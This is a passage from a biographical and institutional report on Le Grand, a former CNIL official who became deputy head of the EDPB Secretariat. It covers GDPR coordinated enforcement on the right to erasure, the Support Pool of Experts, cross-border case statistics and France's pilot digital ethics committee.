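Latombe then asked whether the CNIL needed stronger powers, citing the interior ministry's use of drones. The CNIL had firmly opposed it, but he said the ministry continued because the CNIL could only issue an injunction. Le Grand said that the CNIL's powers were already considerable and that its priority was a simplified procedure for minor cases, in which the chair of the sanctions panel could decide alone. This would save time but would not stop a ministry from ignoring an injunction. He addressed the question more directly when he said that the CNIL's positions influence public debate and can support other people's court cases.

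Le Grand was more direct about resources. The CNIL had 225 staff and would have 245 by the end of 2021, whereas its British counterpart had between 600 and 700. The comparison is a little unfair, because the British authority also enforces freedom-of-information law, which a separate body does in France. He said that, by the European Commission's count, France had the third-worst ratio of data protection staff to population. The CNIL was carrying out about 300 formal inspections a year and had received about 14,000 complaints in each of the previous two years, more than 60 per employee.

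## Work at the European Data Protection Board and on the digital ethics committee

In March 2021 Le Grand told the deputies that the European authorities believed the GDPR needed more cooperation and more staff. That October he left the CNIL for a job in Brussels organising such cooperation. An organisation chart from the EDPS (2021), dated 1 October, lists him as head of activity for "Enforcement Support and Coordination", one of six heads of activity in the EDPB Secretariat under Isabelle Vereecken, its acting head.

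By 1 September 2023 he was Vereecken's deputy, according to a later chart from the EDPS (2023). He was probably promoted in 2022 or 2023, because the IAPP profile that gives his older title also lists him as a speaker at a 2022 conference in France. The charts list him as "deputy head of unit" and CPDP lists him as "deputy head of Secretariat", but these are the same post, because the Secretariat is a unit on the EDPS's chart. His old activity no longer appears on the 2023 chart, because cooperation and enforcement had become part of a legal sector under Carolina Foglia. His new post probably covers more of the Secretariat's work than his first one.

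The EDPS chart updated on 1 January 2026 (EDPS, 2026) and the EU's official directory, *EU Whoiswho*, dated 2 June 2026 (Publications Office of the EU, 2026), both still list him as deputy head. There is no sign that he has moved since. The deputy head is a staff member, unlike the Board's two deputy chairs, whom the members elect from among themselves.

### What the Secretariat does and what the authorities decide

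The EDPS employs the Secretariat's staff, but they take instructions only from the Board's chair, Anu Talus. The Board's annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action* (2026), lists a staff of 47, including some at the EDPS who provide administrative services, and a budget of €8.8 million for the whole Board. In 2025 the Secretariat organised more than 500 meetings, led the drafting of 21 opinions and contributed to eight more. It also drafts guidelines and binding decisions.

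This gives the staff some influence, since a draft does much to determine what the members debate, but only the members can adopt it. In June 2026, for example, the members considered a common data-breach reporting form from the technology subgroup that Le Grand used to coordinate. According to the EDPB's *Final Minutes 121st meeting* (2026), 26 EU members voted for the form and one abstained. The Secretariat also presented its own plan for how many events it had the time and resources to organise each year.

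### Coordinated enforcement and the right to erasure

Le Grand worked especially on two of the Board's schemes, according to the IAPP profile: the Support Pool of Experts and the Coordinated Enforcement Framework (CEF). Under the CEF, national authorities examine the same topic in the same period. The Board set up the framework in October 2020, a year before he joined the Secretariat. Its first three actions concerned public bodies' use of cloud services, the role of data protection officers, and people's right to see the data an organisation holds about them.

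The fourth, in 2025, was on the right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten. The Board chose it in October 2024 because people use this right often and complain about it often. Its register of final decisions in cross-border cases contains more than 500 that concern erasure, more than on any other topic, according to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). (A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.)

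The GDPR gives six grounds for erasure. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data, or the person may have withdrawn the consent that its use depended on. The GDPR also gives five exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal duties to keep data, and legal claims.

Suppose a customer closes an account with an online shop and asks it to delete everything. The shop no longer needs the customer's browsing history and must erase it, but tax law may require it to keep the invoices for years. Its backups also contain the customer's record, mixed in with thousands of others. Someone at the shop has to know all this and reply in time.

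Thirty-two authorities joined the action voluntarily. They agreed on a questionnaire in English, had it translated into twenty languages and began the action on 5 March 2025. Each authority chose which organisations to contact and the legal form of its inquiry. Nine opened formal investigations or continued existing ones. The other 23 began with fact-finding, and 14 of them said they would decide on any follow-up once they had the results.

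The authorities submitted national reports in September 2025. Luxembourg's authority, for example, questioned several organisations based there and wrote a report that became part of the European one (CNPD, *The right to erasure in practice*, 2026). Seven German authorities wrote a single report, while Austria's sent only figures. The Board adopted the European report on 10 February 2026.

In all, 764 organisations answered the questionnaire. The authorities rated their overall compliance as "average", with differences by size, sector and the number of requests they received. They found seven recurring problems:

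| Problem | Main recommendation |
|---|---|
| No documented, up-to-date procedure for requests | Set deadlines and steps, and say who is responsible |
| Little or no staff training | Train staff regularly for their own roles |
| People receive too little information about the right | Review privacy notices and make them clearer |
| Organisations misuse or misunderstand the exceptions | Involve legal or compliance staff in refusals |
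| Organisations struggle to decide how long to keep data | Record any law that requires them to keep it |
| Data remain in back-ups | Follow established standards for destroying data |
| Organisations anonymise data badly instead of deleting them | Authorities and the Board could give more practical guidance |

The last problem is partly technical. If the shop removes the customer's name but keeps a detailed order history, somebody may still be able to identify the customer, in which case the shop has not really anonymised the data. In June 2026 the Board's members were still debating draft guidelines on anonymisation. Several objected to treating encryption as anonymisation, and they sent the passage on encryption back to the technology subgroup.

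The "average" rating is a rough guide at best. The authorities that opened formal investigations each examined three to nine organisations, while those in Bulgaria and Poland contacted thousands. There were only 764 replies across all countries, so most of the organisations contacted cannot have answered, and those that did may have been better prepared than the rest. The Board also warned that respondents may have understood the questions differently in different languages. The list of problems is better evidence than the rating, particularly because the 2024 action on the right of access had already found missing procedures and poor information.

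The joint report's recommendations are not binding on the organisations it describes, and any order or fine has to come from a national authority. An action of this kind can show authorities where to look and where guidance is missing, but how strictly they follow up depends on the country.

For 2026 the Board chose an organisation's duty to tell people clearly how it uses their data, under Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR, according to the law firms Matheson (*EDPB publishes CEF report on the right to erasure*) and McCann FitzGerald (*Delete and Disclose*).

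On 11 November 2026 the EDPB announced that the 2027 action will examine automated decisions in recruitment, including those made with AI, and will concentrate on tools that screen job candidates. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a related right to information about them. Le Grand had argued in 2021 that regulators could apply the GDPR's existing principles to AI if they understood the technology. The 2027 action will test that argument in practice, since the authorities will have to establish whether a recruiter makes the decision or just accepts the software's ranking.

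### The Support Pool of Experts

Some authorities have few engineers, as the CNIL did when Le Grand took over its expertise service. The Support Pool of Experts lets them get specialist help for a project without creating a permanent post. Outside experts apply to join a reserve list through a public call. An authority can propose a project, and the Board then commissions someone to carry it out. The result may be a report, a tool or training material.

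One such project supported the work on erasure. Authorities had published hundreds of decisions, which were hard to compare, so the Board commissioned Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian law professor, to write a digest of decisions on the rights to erasure and to object. He completed it in December 2022, and the Board published it in 2023. An expert from the pool had updated it by June 2026.

Experts also worked on the risks of AI systems in 2024, and in June 2025 the Board published training material on secure AI systems that process personal data, with one course for lawyers and data protection officers and another for technical staff. Each group needs some of the other's knowledge, since a lawyer may not know that a model can reveal parts of its training data, and an engineer may not know when the law requires preventing such a leak.

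The experts' conclusions are their own. At the June 2026 meeting the members only "took note" of the updated digest, and one of them complained that outsiders still mistook such reports for the Board's work. The Board had also commissioned a project from the expert pool on how far the public accepts smart glasses, which can film people without their noticing. Separately, the members agreed to prepare their own short document on the glasses by the autumn, with recommendations on privacy.

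Le Grand's connection with both schemes is well supported, but only in general terms. The profile that mentions them describes his first post at the Board. Neither the erasure report's account of its method nor the minutes on the digest credit him. The report and minutes are good evidence of what the schemes produced, but weak evidence of his own contribution to any one project.

### Cross-border cases and the complaint of slowness

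Most of the Board's enforcement work concerns cross-border cases under the one-stop shop. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025 Executive Summary* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| New cross-border cases in the Board's register | 414 |
| One-stop-shop procedures started | 1,299 |
| Of these, procedures that led to final decisions | 572 |

National authorities issued the final decisions. They also imposed €1.15 billion in fines over the year, according to the EDPB. If authorities disagree about a lead authority's draft, the Board can settle the dispute with a binding decision, which the lead authority must follow in its own final decision.

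The figures do not show how long the cases took, so they do not resolve the criticism that Le Grand faced in 2021, when Latombe asked him about Ireland. There could be many decisions on simple complaints and still be a few very slow investigations of large companies. The totals also do not show whether different countries treat similar cases alike.

The Board has partly blamed a lack of resources. In September 2022 its chair at the time, Andrea Jelinek, warned that the Secretariat was understaffed and might soon be unable to fulfil its legal duties, which would weaken enforcement and undermine the GDPR's credibility. The EFDPO's *Lack of resources puts enforcement of individuals’ data protection rights at risk* reproduces her statement. In the annual report for 2025, Vereecken said that she had been too cautious in her early requests for staff and that staffing no longer matched the workload,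 although the Secretariat had secured an increase for 2026.

More staff in Brussels would help the Secretariat with disputes, meetings and drafting. They would do less to reduce delays inside national authorities, because the Secretariat cannot take over an investigation or order a lead authority to finish one. The EU addressed those delays more directly in late 2025 by adopting a regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border investigations. The regulation applies only from April 2027, so its effect is not yet known.

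The Board's own response to uneven practice has been more modest. In a statement adopted in Helsinki in July 2025, it promised ready-made templates, more consistent guidance and closer contact with the organisations that have to comply. Its enforcement subgroup followed up with a workshop in Luxembourg on how authorities handle complaints, which several members found useful. In June 2026 the subgroup had only one coordinator and was asking for a second.

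Disputes over who decides have also reached the EU's courts, where the Board was a party to 15 cases in 2025. Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp had brought nine of them, the Irish authority three, and TikTok one. The Irish authority argued that the Board had exceeded its powers by ordering it to investigate Meta's services further, but the General Court rejected that argument in January 2025. The judgment strengthened the Board's position against a lead authority that investigates too narrowly, though that authority still carries out the investigation.

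The Secretariat worked with outside lawyers on the Board's strategy, written arguments and hearings in these cases. Myriam Gufflet heads a separate litigation sector, and it is unclear how much of this work Le Grand oversees as deputy head.

### The pilot committee on digital ethics

While he was at the CNIL, Le Grand became a member of the CNPEN (Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique). The committee dates from December 2019 and worked alongside the CCNE, the national ethics committee, which had until then dealt mainly with medicine and the life sciences. The CNPEN gave advice and, unlike a data protection authority, could not investigate or fine anyone.

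The CCNE's *Les membres du CNPEN* lists 26 members, with the computer scientist Claude Kirchner as director. Many were researchers in computer science or AI, but the committee also included lawyers, doctors, an economist, a historian of religions and the scientific director of Renault. One member, Valéria Faure-Muntian, was a deputy and the secretary of the parliamentary mission on digital sovereignty that questioned Le Grand in 2021.

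The committee could consider questions from outside or choose its own. It then formed a working group, which could include non-members, to draft an opinion. The full committee met monthly to debate the drafts, according to the CCNE's *Fonctionnement du CNPEN*. For narrower subjects, it could instead issue a statement or a short "watch bulletin". It also held public consultations and worked with other bodies, including the CNIL.

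This procedure makes it difficult to credit an opinion to any one member. The committee published opinions on conversational agents in 2021 and on generative AI in 2023, but Le Grand's membership alone is not evidence that he helped draft either. His knowledge of data protection would have been relevant, since conversations with a chatbot can contain a lot of personal data, but several other members would also have had relevant knowledge.

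The dates of his membership are also only partly known. He was a member by June 2021 and still appeared on the committee's list after he moved to the EDPB that October. He may have joined as early as December 2019, six months after he became deputy secretary-general of the CNIL.

His clearest contribution was to a conference on digital technology and the pandemic, which the committee helped hold online on 11 June 2021. He took part in the session on teleworking, and the programme, the CNPEN's *Numérique et pandémie* (2021), lists him first of five speakers. The others were Rochdi Moubakir, a regional deputy director at the public employment service; Véronique Poulard, a consultant who had managed human resources in finance; Jean Deydier, the founder of two associations that help people get online; and Laurence Devillers, an AI researcher and fellow committee member.

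Le Grand may have chaired the session, since the other sessions' lists also begin with a committee member. The programme describes the speakers' careers but not their arguments, so it does not show his views on teleworking. The choice of speakers suggests that the discussion included people without good Internet access as well as employers and their staff. The programme credits other members, but not Le Grand, with the committee's bulletins on telemedicine and disinformation.

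The programme helps with the earlier uncertainty about his international roles. In June 2021 he still held all three, in the technology subgroup, at ISO and at ENISA. He held them for the "CEPD", described in the programme as the group of Europe's counterparts to the CNIL, so "CEPD" here means the Board. This supports the view that MLex named the wrong body.

A permanent committee, the CCNEN (Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique), has since replaced the pilot committee. None of Le Grand's biographies mentions a seat on it, but this is weak evidence that he has none. Two of them date from his first post at the EDPB, before the permanent committee existed, and the CPDP profile also omits his membership of the pilot committee.
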